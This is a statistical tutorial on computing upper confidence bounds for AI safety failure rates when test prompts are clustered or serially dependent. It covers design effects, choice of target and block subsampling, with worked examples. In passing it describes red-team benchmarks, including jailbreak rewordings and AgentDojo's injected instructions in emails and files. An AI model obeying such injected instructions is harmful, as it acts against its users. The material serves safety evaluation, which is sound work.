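# Block subsampling for confidence bounds on AI safety failure rates when test items are dependent

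## What a bound on a failure rate says, and what it assumes about the test items

Block subsampling estimates how far an average may be from the true value when the observations are related to one another. *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions* (Politis and Romano, 1994) sets out the general approach, which also works for time series, where each value tends to resemble the ones just before it. AI safety evaluators can use it to bound how often a model behaves unsafely when the test cases are too similar to count as independent evidence.

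In a safety evaluation, testers run the model on a set of prompts, many of them designed to provoke harmful output, and score each response as safe or unsafe. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical evidence. An *item* is one scored test case, either a prompt and its response or one turn of a conversation. The *observed rate*, p̂, is the share of unsafe items among the n items in the test. The *failure rate*, p, is the share of unsafe items the testers would find if they could run every item the test represents.

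The meaning of "every item the test stands for" is partly a choice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, and the example below uses the same assumption.

### From an observed rate to an upper bound

If a model gives unsafe responses to 100 of 1,000 prompts, the observed rate p̂ is 10%. A second evaluation with 1,000 new prompts of the same kind might give 9.2%, and a third 11%. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the observed rate over such repetitions. For independent items it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p is unknown, testers substitute p̂, which here gives √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points.

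With this many independent items, the observed rates from repeated evaluations roughly follow a normal curve, and 5% of a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre. So p̂ is more than 1.645 standard errors below the true rate p in about one evaluation out of twenty. In the other nineteen, p̂ + 1.645 × (standard error) is above p. This sum is the one-sided 95% *upper confidence bound*. In the example, it is 10% + 1.645 × 0.95 points, or 11.6%.

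The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular bound of 11.6%, which either lies above the true rate or doesn't. *Coverage* is the share of repeated evaluations in which the bound holds. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) measures coverage for two-sided intervals by fixing a true rate in a simulation, drawing many samples, computing an interval from each, and counting how often the interval contains the true rate. A method with a stated level of 95% but coverage of 70% has failed, even if its arithmetic looks correct on any one data set.

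Safety claims use an upper bound on the failure rate because underestimating that rate is the more serious mistake. A two-sided 95% interval allots half of its 5% error allowance to the opposite mistake. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, puts upper bounds on the rates of unauthorized actions and of irreversible actions without human approval, and a lower bound on the rate of desirable behaviour, such as handing over to a human when the task requires it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical acceptance rule for a customer-support model: accept a version only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. Under such a rule, an error in the bound can lead to the wrong deployment decision.

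The normal-curve formula is unreliable when failures are very rare. With no failures, it gives a standard error of zero and a bound of zero, even though the true rate could be higher. An exact calculation instead sets the bound at the true rate that would produce no failures only 5% of the time. For no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, Kaur gives a bound of 0.57%. This calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent.

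### Where independence enters the formula

Write Xᵢ = 1 if item i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and the observed rate is their average. The variance of an average is

Var(p̂) = (1/n²) × [ sum of the n variances + sum of the covariances of all pairs i ≠ j ].

The covariance of two items is positive if a failure on one makes a failure on the other more likely. If the items are independent, every covariance is zero, and the variance of the observed failure rate is n × p(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n, the square of the standard error above.

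This step discards all the covariances. With 1,000 items, the bracket holds 1,000 variances and 999,000 covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Modest covariances in a small fraction of those pairs can add up to more than all the variances combined. As Zhao argues, evaluators have to justify independence, and they cannot do so by running more tests; 2,000 positively dependent responses can carry far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

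*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on long-term memory in language models, explicitly states that the intervals around its failure rates assume independent, identically distributed prompts. The intervals allow for correlation between responses to the same prompt, which are likely to fail in the same way. The same concern applies to prompts that resemble each other.

### Clusters, and what 1,000 prompts are worth

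Many safety benchmarks contain such prompts because of how they are built. A *template* is a fixed wording, such as a role-play set-up, into which benchmark makers insert different requests. Kaur observes that evaluators generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so responses within a family tend to have the same outcome. The items in *SameFact* (2026), which compares how models respond to the same safety facts across interfaces, come from 43 template families, and its analysis separately checks for the resulting dependence.

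A *cluster* is a group of items that share something of this kind and so tend to fail together. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two items from the same cluster. The cluster has no effect on the variance when ρ = 0. At ρ = 1, all its items have the same outcome, so testing more than one of them adds no information.

Now suppose that the 1,000 prompts in the example come from 20 templates with 50 requests each, and that ρ = 0.2. This correlation would arise if one template in five drew an unsafe response about 37% of the time and the other four about 3%, which is a plausible pattern for attack prompts. The observed failure rate then depends heavily on how many of the high-failure templates happen to be among the 20.

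To calculate how dependence affects the variance, suppose there are n items in clusters of m, and items from different clusters are independent.

1. Each item has m − 1 partners in its cluster, so n(m − 1) of the covariances are not zero.
2. By the definition of correlation, each of these equals ρ × p(1 − p).
3. The bracket in the variance formula is therefore n × p(1 − p) + n(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p).
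4. Dividing by n² gives Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second factor is the *design effect*, D, which is the true variance of the observed rate divided by the variance it would have if the items were independent. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term in 1965 for samples of people who live in the same neighbourhoods. The *effective sample size*, n divided by D, is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise estimate of the rate.

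For the 20 templates, D = 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The standard error grows by a factor of √D, about 3.3, from 0.95 to 3.1 percentage points. This raises the upper bound from 11.6% to about 15.1%, and the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 93 independent ones. With the same responses, a developer with a 12% limit would pass under the first bound but fail under the second.

The first calculation also has poor coverage. Its margin of 1.645 supposed standard errors is only half of one true standard error, so a bound labeled 95% would hold in roughly 69% of repeated evaluations.

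Adding requests to the same templates barely helps. The table keeps the observed rate at 10% and ρ at 0.2, and varies the design.

| Design | Items | D | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 11.6% |
| 40 templates × 25 | 1,000 | 5.8 | 172 | 2.3 | 13.8% |
| 20 templates × 25 | 500 | 5.8 | 86 | 3.2 | 15.3% |
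| 20 templates × 50 | 1,000 | 10.8 | 93 | 3.1 | 15.1% |
| 20 templates × 500 | 10,000 | 100.8 | 99 | 3.0 | 15.0% |

Using ten times as many prompts tightens the bound by about a tenth of a point, while using twice as many templates, with no more prompts, tightens it by more than a full point. This is because there is a limit to how much information one cluster can contribute. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), on human comparisons of model outputs, gives a formula for how many observations from a single cluster match a given number of independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, it takes 16 items to reach an effective size of 4 and 196 items to reach 4.9. The effective size of a cluster always stays below 1/ρ, which is 5 here, so twenty templates can never be worth more than 100 independent prompts.

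Correlations in practice can be much higher than 0.2. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, has an average ρ of 0.896 over 30 models. Its design effect is about 40, and correcting for it widens a 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. Miller found that standard errors corrected directly for clustering were up to three times as large as uncorrected ones. The benchmarks in both cases test capability rather than safety, so they show how large the problem can be, but not how large it is likely to be in a red-team test.

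The 15.1% bound needs two cautions. The design effect describes variance, and Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is only a first approximation. The number of clusters also matters, since 20 templates give an imprecise estimate of how much templates differ. Anglin simulated texts from 20 people, about 30 texts each, with ρ near 0.1. Intervals that used the effective sample size alone had 93.0% coverage, and widening them further for the small number of people raised coverage to 94.7%. In the template example, the same widening replaces 1.645 with 1.73 and would raise the bound to 15.4%.

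### Stationarity and mixing

To use the formula for D, we have to know which items belong together and estimate ρ, and the items have to fall into separate groups of similar size. Real items may not form such groups, because an item can share a template with some neighbours, a request with others and a conversation with still others. An alternative is to treat the items as a sequence, in the order of the list, and estimate from the sequence how strongly neighbouring items depend on each other. The usual theory for this assumes that the sequence has two properties.

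*Stationarity* means that the joint behaviour of a stretch of items does not depend on where in the sequence the stretch begins. Die rolls are stationary because five rolls in a row behave alike whether they start at the first roll or the thousandth. Daily temperatures from January to July are not, because a week in July is very different from a week in January. TU Delft's *Time Series Stationarity*, a textbook chapter, likewise classes pure noise as stationary and series with a trend or a seasonal pattern as non-stationary. A benchmark that starts with mild requests and ends with its hardest attacks resembles the temperature series, because its later items differ systematically from its earlier ones.

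Items in a stationary sequence can depend on each other. *Strong mixing* requires this dependence to fade toward zero as the items get further apart. *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions* (Bradley, 2005) gives the formal definition, which compares P(A and B) with P(A) × P(B) for any event A in the past of the sequence and any event B at least k steps later. The two quantities are equal when A and B are independent. The sequence is strongly mixing if the largest gap between them, over all such pairs of events, shrinks to zero as k grows.

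Rainy and dry days within one season are a reasonable everyday example of dependence that fades quickly. Suppose that rain follows a rainy day 70% of the time and a dry day 30% of the time, and that nothing before yesterday matters. With no information about earlier days, the chance of rain is 50%. After a rainy day, it is 70% one day later, 58% two days later and 50.5% five days later. Bradley notes that stationary chains of this sort with finitely many states mix if and only if every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period.

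A sequence can be stationary without mixing. An example is the sequence of tosses from a coin drawn at random from a bag that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Twenty heads at the start make it almost certain that the coin has two heads, and so that a toss a million places later will also be heads. However far apart two events are in the sequence, the gap between their joint probability and the product of their separate probabilities can still be about 1/4, the largest possible value. Variation within a sequence can only reveal influences that change within it, so anyone who estimated the uncertainty from this one sequence would go badly wrong. A run from the two-headed coin shows no variation, although another draw from the bag could have given an average of one half.

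*Scalable subsampling* (2021) lists these two properties, strict stationarity and strong mixing, as conditions under which subsampling remains valid for dependent data. Politis, Romano and Wolf (2001), in *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling*, describe the crux of the method as recomputing a statistic over subsamples of the data. For a safety evaluation, the statistic is the observed failure rate and the subsamples are *blocks*, runs of consecutive items that are each treated as a small copy of the whole evaluation. Neighbouring items keep their dependence inside a block, so the rates from many blocks vary more than they would if the items were independent. Block subsampling rescales this variation to the size of the full test and uses it to estimate the uncertainty of p̂. It doesn't require a list of clusters, a value for ρ or a model of why the items fail together.

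## Deciding which failure rate is wanted and what the items share

Before computing a bound, evaluators have to decide which failure rate, called the *target*, it should cover. The same responses can give very different bounds for different targets.

In the running example, a model responded unsafely to 100 of 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, with ρ = 0.2. The bound of 15.1% treats those 20 templates as a sample of the templates that attackers might write. Suppose the developer only wants the failure rate for these 20 templates, over all the requests that could go into them. Every repetition of the test would then use the same 20 templates, so the differences between them would no longer cause any error. These differences make up a share ρ of each item's variance. Without them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.85 percentage points, and the bound is 11.4%. With a limit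 of 12%, the developer would pass if the target is these 20 templates and fail if it is all the templates attackers might write, so an evaluator who chooses the target after seeing the results can choose whether the developer passes.

### Three possible targets

The narrowest target is the failure rate on this exact list of prompts. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on the next. For this target, that randomness is the only source of sampling error. If prompt i has probability pᵢ of an unsafe response, the variance of the observed rate is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the prompts, divided by the number of prompts n.

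Ye (2026) points out in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty between them are not noise. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. The score is 50% on every run and has no sampling error, yet with 1,000 problems the formula for independent items would give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Some evaluations remove the randomness by design. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks that try to elicit harmful behaviour, for example, uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The observed rate on a fixed list of prompts is then the failure rate for that list.

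Ye recommends this target for reporting a score on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems. In a safety evaluation, it suits questions such as whether an update has fixed a known list of attacks.

Most safety claims concern a larger population of prompts, templates or hazards that the list represents. Sampling error then includes the choice of items as well as the randomness of the responses. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy*, over all similar questions. The usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

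Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect on one coding benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They gave 99 problems to 16 models, five times each under each of two prompts. An interval that treats all 495 runs under one prompt as independent was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed list. Both errors follow from the correlation ρ between runs of the same problem, which was 0.744 for the median model. For new problems, the interval should be too narrow by the square root of the design effect, √(1 + 4 × 0.744), or 1.99. For the fixed list, only a share 1 − ρ of the variance is sampling error, so the interval should be too wide by √(1/(1 − 0.744)), or 1.98.

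An evaluator who wants a population failure rate also has to choose whether it covers new requests from the same templates, new templates, or new kinds of hazard. The test has fewer independent draws at each broader level. For example, a test with 1,000 requests may have 20 templates and only five hazards. Evaluators also rarely draw requests, templates or hazards at random. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems they could get, and they call it an idealisation to treat their results as estimates for a population.

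Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, treat building a benchmark as drawing a question and then drawing a phrasing for it. All the phrasings usually come from the same people or the same pipeline, so the items share a style. No calculation within the benchmark can show how different the failure rate would have been with another team's phrasings.

Decision-makers often want another rate, the failure rate in use after release. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks should mainly predict such outcomes, including safety incidents. Sampling error in estimating this rate comes from which users, conversations and days end up in the data. The larger problem is that test prompts differ from real ones. This difference biases the estimate, and a confidence bound computed from the test prompts does not account for that bias.

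Results from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, suggest how large the bias could be. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the requests in plain wording and 95% of the same requests with a persuasion technique called misrepresentation. If one harmful request in ten used that technique in practice and the rest were plain, the failure rate would be 36.5%, and if half used it, the rate would be 62.5%. A bound for this target needs a sample of real traffic, or at least good information about how common each kind of request is. Either may go out of date, because attackers adapt. In *AgentDojo*, a test of attacks on AI agents, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on a static set of attacks, because it is very easy to build a defence against any particular one.

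Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state, among other things, which factors they average over and which they hold fixed. For the running example, the entry could be "the share of unsafe responses over new role-play templates of the kind our red team writes, filled with new requests about fraud, at the default randomness setting, as scored by version 2 of our judge model". Block subsampling suits a population target like this because it counts differences between stretches of the list as sampling error. If the target is the failure rate on a fixed list, the bound will usually be higher than necessary.

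### Recording what the items share

The next task is to record everything that each item shares with other items. A spreadsheet with one row per item is enough, as in this imaginary test:

| Position | Request | Wording | Hazard | Conversation | Turn | Sample | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | plain | fraud | C1 | 1 | 1 | J |
| 2 | R1 | plain | fraud | C2 | 1 | 2 | J |
| 3 | R1 | slang | fraud | C3 | 1 | 1 | J |
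| 4 | R2 | slang | malware | C4 | 1 | 1 | J |
| 5 | R3 | plain | malware | C5 | 1 | 1 | J |
| 6 | R3 | follow-up | malware | C5 | 2 | 1 | J |

Items 1 and 2 are repeated samples of one prompt, and item 3 is a paraphrase of it. Items 3 and 4 use the same template, and items 5 and 6 are turns of one conversation. The same judge scores all six items.

Repeated samples tend to be very similar. On average, the models that Zhou and colleagues tested passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which uses two safety benchmarks, handles repeats by giving each prompt its own baseline in the statistical model. This links repeats of the same prompt but not different prompts from the same template, so the template needs its own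 column.

If a benchmark pairs every request with every template, each item belongs to two clusters. This is a *crossed design*, and its variance has separate parts for requests and for templates. It is awkward for any method that relies on list order, because no order puts all related items next to each other. Sorting by request scatters each template across the whole list, so two items that share a template can be thousands of places apart and still tend to fail together.

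Conversations need a turn number as well as a label, since earlier turns can change later ones.

A shared judge is harder to deal with. Many evaluators score responses with a language model, and a model that is too lenient lowers the observed failure rate for the whole test without adding any variation between items. The judge in SORRY-Bench, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good agreement, but the remaining errors could still be mostly in one direction. Evaluators have to check a sample of responses by hand to see whether they are.

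The record should also include the date, machine and batch of each run. Zhou and colleagues warn that caching by the model's provider, or gradual changes in the service, would link runs that they assume to be independent. They could not rule this out because they didn't know the order in which providers processed their requests. Runs can also become linked unintentionally, for example if AI agents in different runs can read and write the same files.

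### How five safety benchmarks are built

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions. Its 325 templates have slots for people from two social groups and expand into 58,492 items. Each template produces 8 to 200 items, and most produce at least 100. Within a template, items come in sets of four, because the context either settles the answer or leaves it open, and the question asks for either the person who fits the stereotype or the person who doesn't. Most stereotypes have at least two templates, so the clusters are nested, with sets of four inside templates and templates inside stereotypes. If ρ were 0.2 within templates, the 58,492 items would be worth at most 325/0.2, or 1,625, independent ones.

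Items in a BBQ cluster don't always fail together. When the context settles the answer, each of the two people is the right answer to one of the two questions. A model that always names the stereotyped person gets one question right and the other wrong, so the correlation within that pair is negative. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version for Bangladesh, is simpler. Its main version has exactly eight items per template, so the formula for equal clusters applies directly and gives D = 1 + 7ρ.

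HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images. Each attack method turns a behaviour into several test prompts, and Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 methods on 33 models. The prompts for one behaviour form a cluster, and so do the prompts from one method. A fine-tuned language model scores most behaviours, but the 100 copyright behaviours are scored by a separate test for copied text. Attacks succeeded less often on the copyright behaviours, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to the stricter test, so part of the difference between the two groups comes from the scoring.

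SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories. Xie and colleagues also reworded each request in 20 ways, from slang to ciphers, for another 8,800 prompts. The design is crossed, with each request appearing in 21 items and each wording in 440. GPT-4o's published compliance rate over the 21 wordings ranges from 0% in one of the ciphers to 95%, with an average of about 46% and a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the target rate includes other wordings of this general kind, the wordings alone contribute a standard error of 27/√21, or about 6 points. Treating all 9,240 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points. The 6-point estimate is rough because Xie and colleagues chose the rewordings for variety and did not sample them at random.

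AgentDojo tests whether an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the emails, web pages and files it reads. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, spread over four simulated environments. Within each environment, every user task is paired with every attacker goal, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases. Each user task forms a cluster of five to nine cases and each attacker goal a cluster of 16 to 40, so a claim about new attacker goals rests on a sample of only 27 goals. In the main comparison of models, all 629 cases also used the same attack wording, a message telling the agent to carry out the malicious task first, so the results can't show how much the success rate depends on that wording. AgentDojo checks by fixed rules whether the attacker's goal was met, so there is no judge model to record.

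XSTest measures whether models refuse too much. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse, describes it as 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts with the same surface templates. Safe and unsafe prompts can therefore share a template, so an evaluator comparing the two sets' refusal rates should not treat them as independent samples.

The record should name the benchmark version, because the counts change between versions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives AgentDojo over 900 combinations of tasks and goals, and *PsychoSafe* lists 19 rewordings for SORRY-Bench instead of 20. *PsychoSafe* also reports that 37 of the 440 SORRY-Bench requests were in its own training data, and it excludes them from its results for plain wording. A model may respond similarly to items it saw in training, so the record should also have a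 column marking those items.

### Finding clusters from the text of the prompts

Sometimes nobody has recorded which prompts belong together. In *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) try to recover the clusters from the text. They study four attacks from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. One attack tries to make a model write JavaScript that uses nonexistent packages.

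Llewellyn and colleagues convert each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, then plot the embeddings in two dimensions to look for groups. For the JavaScript attack, a plot from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, shows no clear groups, but a plot from t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours together, shows distinct ones. The researchers conclude that the prompts are interdependent in all four attacks. The plots are weak evidence on their own, because t-SNE can show groups even in random data.

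Their statistical model estimates the success rate of an attack as follows:

1. Draw a number of clusters, S, from a starting distribution centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. Sort the prompts into S clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. For each cluster, draw a success rate from a Beta distribution based on the successes and failures in that cluster.
4. Average the S rates, giving each cluster equal weight.
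5. Weight the result by how well this grouping explains the observed counts.

Repeating this 10,000 times gives a distribution for the attack's overall success rate. The same draws show how often any two prompts end up in the same cluster.

The results depend on two debatable choices: grouping prompts by meaning and the starting distribution for the number of clusters. Prompts with similar meanings need not fail together. For the JavaScript attack, the model grouped the prompts by the coding task they described. If a benchmark wrapped one jailbreak template around many different topics, the same method could spread that template over many clusters and miss the dependence. Llewellyn and colleagues call the starting distribution relatively diffuse, but for 100 prompts it puts about 95% of its weight between 37 and 65 clusters, which assumes about two prompts per cluster.

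As evidence for the model, they report that it predicted held-out results better than a single-cluster version in all eight comparisons, which covered four attacks on two language models. The single-cluster version is a weak baseline because it gives every prompt the same success rate. Better prediction also doesn't show that the intervals have the right coverage.

Llewellyn and colleagues want to know how a language model is likely to behave in the future, but their method estimates the average rate over the clusters in this list. For a given grouping, the variance of this estimate is roughly (1/S²) times the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ, where pₖ is the rate in cluster k and nₖ is the number of responses there. The formula has no term for differences between clusters, so it leaves out the error from testing these topics and not others.

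A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test has ten topics, with four prompts per topic and 25 runs per prompt. The attack succeeds 10% of the time on half the topics and 90% on the other half, so the average is 50%. Treating the 40 prompts as independent draws gives a standard error of 6.4 points. The formula for the average over clusters takes the clusters into account but gives only 0.95 points. For new topics, the evaluator has to add the variance between topics, divided by the number of topics, to the square of that 0.95-point standard error, which raises the standard error to 12.7 points.

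The equal weights in step 4 also change the quantity being estimated. If nine prompts on one topic each succeed 80% of the time and one prompt on another topic succeeds 20% of the time, the average over prompts is 74% and the average over topics is 50%.

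## Computing the bound from blocks of consecutive items

The idea of estimating an error from pieces of the data goes back at least to P. C. Mahalanobis, who used subsamples to study variability in crop yields in *Recent experiments in statistical sampling in the Indian Statistical Institute* (1946), as Politis and colleagues recount. Carlstein applied the idea to stationary sequences in *The Use of Subseries Values for Estimating the Variance* (1986). Carlstein cut the sequence into adjacent blocks, computed the statistic in each, and used the variance among the blocks to estimate the variance for the whole sequence.

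Künsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, drew blocks at random with replacement, a method now called the block bootstrap. The block bootstrap joins blocks into a new data set of full size, while the subsampling method that Politis and Romano published in 1994 treats each block as a small version of the original data (Tewes, Politis and Nordman, 2019, *Convolved Subsampling Estimation with Applications to Block Bootstrap*). Politis and Romano estimated the whole distribution of the error, whereas Carlstein had estimated only its variance.

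### The theorem for a failure rate

Let p̂ₜ be the observed rate in the block of b items that starts at item t. A test of n items has n − b + 1 such blocks, and most of them overlap. To bound the true rate p, evaluators need the distribution of √n(p̂ − p), the scaled error of the whole test. They can't observe it, because they have one test and don't know p. They can observe the n − b + 1 block deviations

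√b(p̂ₜ − p̂).

Let c(α) be the lower α quantile of these deviations, meaning the smallest value such that at least a share α of the deviations are at or below it. For a 95% bound, α is 0.05. The theorem has these conditions:

- The distribution of √n(p̂ − p) approaches a limit as n grows.
- The block length b grows without limit, but b/n shrinks to zero.
- The sequence is stationary and strongly mixing.

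The distribution of the block deviations then approaches the same limit. If that limit is continuous, the upper bound

p̂ − c(α)/√n

has coverage that approaches 1 − α. The quantile c(α) is normally negative, so the bound lies above p̂. An upper bound needs the lower quantile because it fails when the observed rate happens to come out far below the true one.

Evaluators have to know that the error of a rate shrinks like 1/√n, but they don't have to know the shape of the limiting distribution of √n(p̂ − p). For safe-or-unsafe outcomes, this distribution exists under fairly mild conditions. Tewes and colleagues give sufficient conditions for averages, which restrict extreme values and require a minimum speed of mixing. Outcomes of 0 and 1 have no extreme values, so it is enough that the mixing gap between items k steps apart shrinks at least as fast as 1/k^β for some β above 1, and that the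 variance of √n(p̂ − p) does not vanish in the limit. The limiting distribution is then normal, and its variance, σ², is p(1 − p) times the design effect D of a long test.

Politis and colleagues need the same speed of mixing to prove that the method works when evaluators choose b from the data. If b depends only on n, strong mixing at any speed is enough, provided the limit exists. They also note that the stationarity assumption can be relaxed somewhat.

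### Why a short block can represent the whole test

In a stationary sequence, each block is a sample of b consecutive items from the same process as the full test, with the dependence between neighbours intact. The quantity √b(p̂ₜ − p) therefore has exactly the same distribution as the scaled error in a test of b items. If b is large enough, this distribution and the one for n items are both close to the same limit, and therefore to each other.

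The earlier example of rainy and dry days shows how fast this can happen. Days that are k days apart have a correlation of 0.4 to the power k. The variance of the scaled error is 2.11 × p(1 − p) for a block of 10 days, 2.31 × p(1 − p) for 100 days and 2.33 × p(1 − p) for 1,000 days. The variance for a 10-day block is already about 90% of the variance for a very long record.

A single block gives only one draw from this distribution, so the method uses every block. Mixing makes distant blocks nearly independent, so the share of blocks with a deviation below any given value converges as the sequence gets longer. With 1,000 items and b = 25, there are 976 blocks, but only 40 fit in the sequence without overlapping, so the 976 block rates carry far less information than 976 independent rates would.

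The last step is to replace the unknown p with p̂. This shifts every block deviation by √b(p̂ − p), which is the scaled error of the full test multiplied by √(b/n). That factor is 0.16 for 1,000 items and b = 25, and it shrinks to zero as b/n does, but more slowly.

For independent data, evaluators could use any subset of b items as a subsample. Politis and colleagues warn that this generally fails for time series because it ignores the order of the observations, so each subsample has to be a block of b consecutive items.

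The results above apply to very long sequences. In short ones, coverage can be much lower than the stated level. Politis and colleagues simulated 1,000 series of 250 values, in which each value depended on the one before, and computed symmetric 95% intervals for the mean with four block lengths. When neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.5, the best block length gave 90% coverage. When the correlation was 0.95, the best gave 73%. The design effect at the higher correlation is about 39, so the 250 values gave about as much information about the mean as six independent ones, and any method would probably have done poorly without more knowledge of the process.

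### The algorithm, worked by hand

1. List the outcomes in their recorded order, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and compute p̂.
2. Choose a block length b, long enough to contain most of the dependence and still short compared with n.
3. Compute the rate p̂ₜ in every block of b consecutive items. After the first block, this only takes adding the item that enters and subtracting the one that leaves.
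4. Compute the deviation √b(p̂ₜ − p̂) for each block.
5. Sort the deviations and find c(α).
6. Report p̂ − c(α)/√n as the upper bound.

Suppose that a test of 20 items gives these outcomes:

0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0

Six of the items are unsafe, so p̂ is 30%. With b = 4 there are 17 blocks. The first block, items 1 to 4, contains two failures, as does the second, items 2 to 5. The last block, items 17 to 20, contains one.

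| Failures in block | Number of blocks | Block rate | Deviation, √4 × (block rate − 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% | −0.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 25% | −0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 75% | 0.9 |

For a 90% bound, α is 0.1. The lowest deviation, −0.6, occurs in 4 of the 17 blocks, or 24%, so c(0.1) = −0.6. The bound is 0.3 + 0.6/√20, or 43.4%.

The block rates show how much the failure rate varies on a test of four items. Steps 4 and 6 convert that variation to the size of the full test. Reading the bound directly from the block rates, for example by taking their 90th percentile (75% here), would be a mistake because it skips this conversion.

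Twenty items are only enough to illustrate the arithmetic. At most five of the 17 blocks can be chosen without overlap, and b is a fifth of n, but the theorem requires b/n to be close to zero.

### Variants of the bound

Since the limit is normal for a failure rate, evaluators can estimate its variance from the blocks and take the quantile from the normal curve. The variance estimate is the average of the squared block deviations,

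σ̂² = average of b(p̂ₜ − p̂)²,

and the upper bound is p̂ + zσ̂/√n, where z is 1.282 for 90% and 1.645 for 95%. In the example, σ̂² = (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.81)/17 = 0.231, and the 90% bound is 43.8%. Dividing σ̂² by p̂(1 − p̂), which is 0.21, gives an estimated design effect of 1.10. Evaluators can compare this number with what they know about the clusters in their test.

In *Extrapolation of Subsampling Distribution Estimators*, Bertail and Politis recommend fully overlapping blocks for this estimate. Carlstein's adjacent blocks also work, but for long sequences they make the variance of the estimate about 50% larger.

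Bertail and Politis also point out a small bias. The blocks are part of the data that produced p̂, so they lie closer to p̂ than to the true rate, which makes σ̂² too small by a factor of about 1 − b/n. They advise correcting for this. In the example, dividing σ̂² by 0.8 raises it to 0.288 and the bound to 45.4%. With 1,000 items and b = 25, the same correction makes the margin only 1.3% wider.

A symmetric interval ignores the signs of the deviations. For a two-sided 90% interval, evaluators find the smallest value that at least 90% of the absolute deviations do not exceed, divide it by √n, then add the result to p̂ and subtract it from p̂. The absolute deviations in the example are 0.1 six times, 0.4 five times, 0.6 four times and 0.9 twice, so the value is 0.9 and the interval runs from 9.9% to 50.1%. Its upper end can serve as a one-sided 95% bound if overestimates and underestimates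 of that size are about equally likely. Without that assumption it is still a 90% bound, because the 10% error allowance covers errors in both directions.

Politis and colleagues introduced another version in 2001, which divides by √n − √b instead of √n. Suppose that u is the lower α quantile of √b(p̂ₜ − p), the block deviations from the true rate. Nobody can compute u, but replacing p̂ with p shifts every deviation by the same amount, so

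u = c(α) + √b(p̂ − p).

The event √n(p̂ − p) ≥ u has a probability close to 1 − α. Substituting for u and collecting terms turns this event into (√n − √b)(p̂ − p) ≥ c(α), which is the same as

p ≤ p̂ − c(α)/(√n − √b).

The example gives 0.3 + 0.6/(4.47 − 2), or 54.3%.

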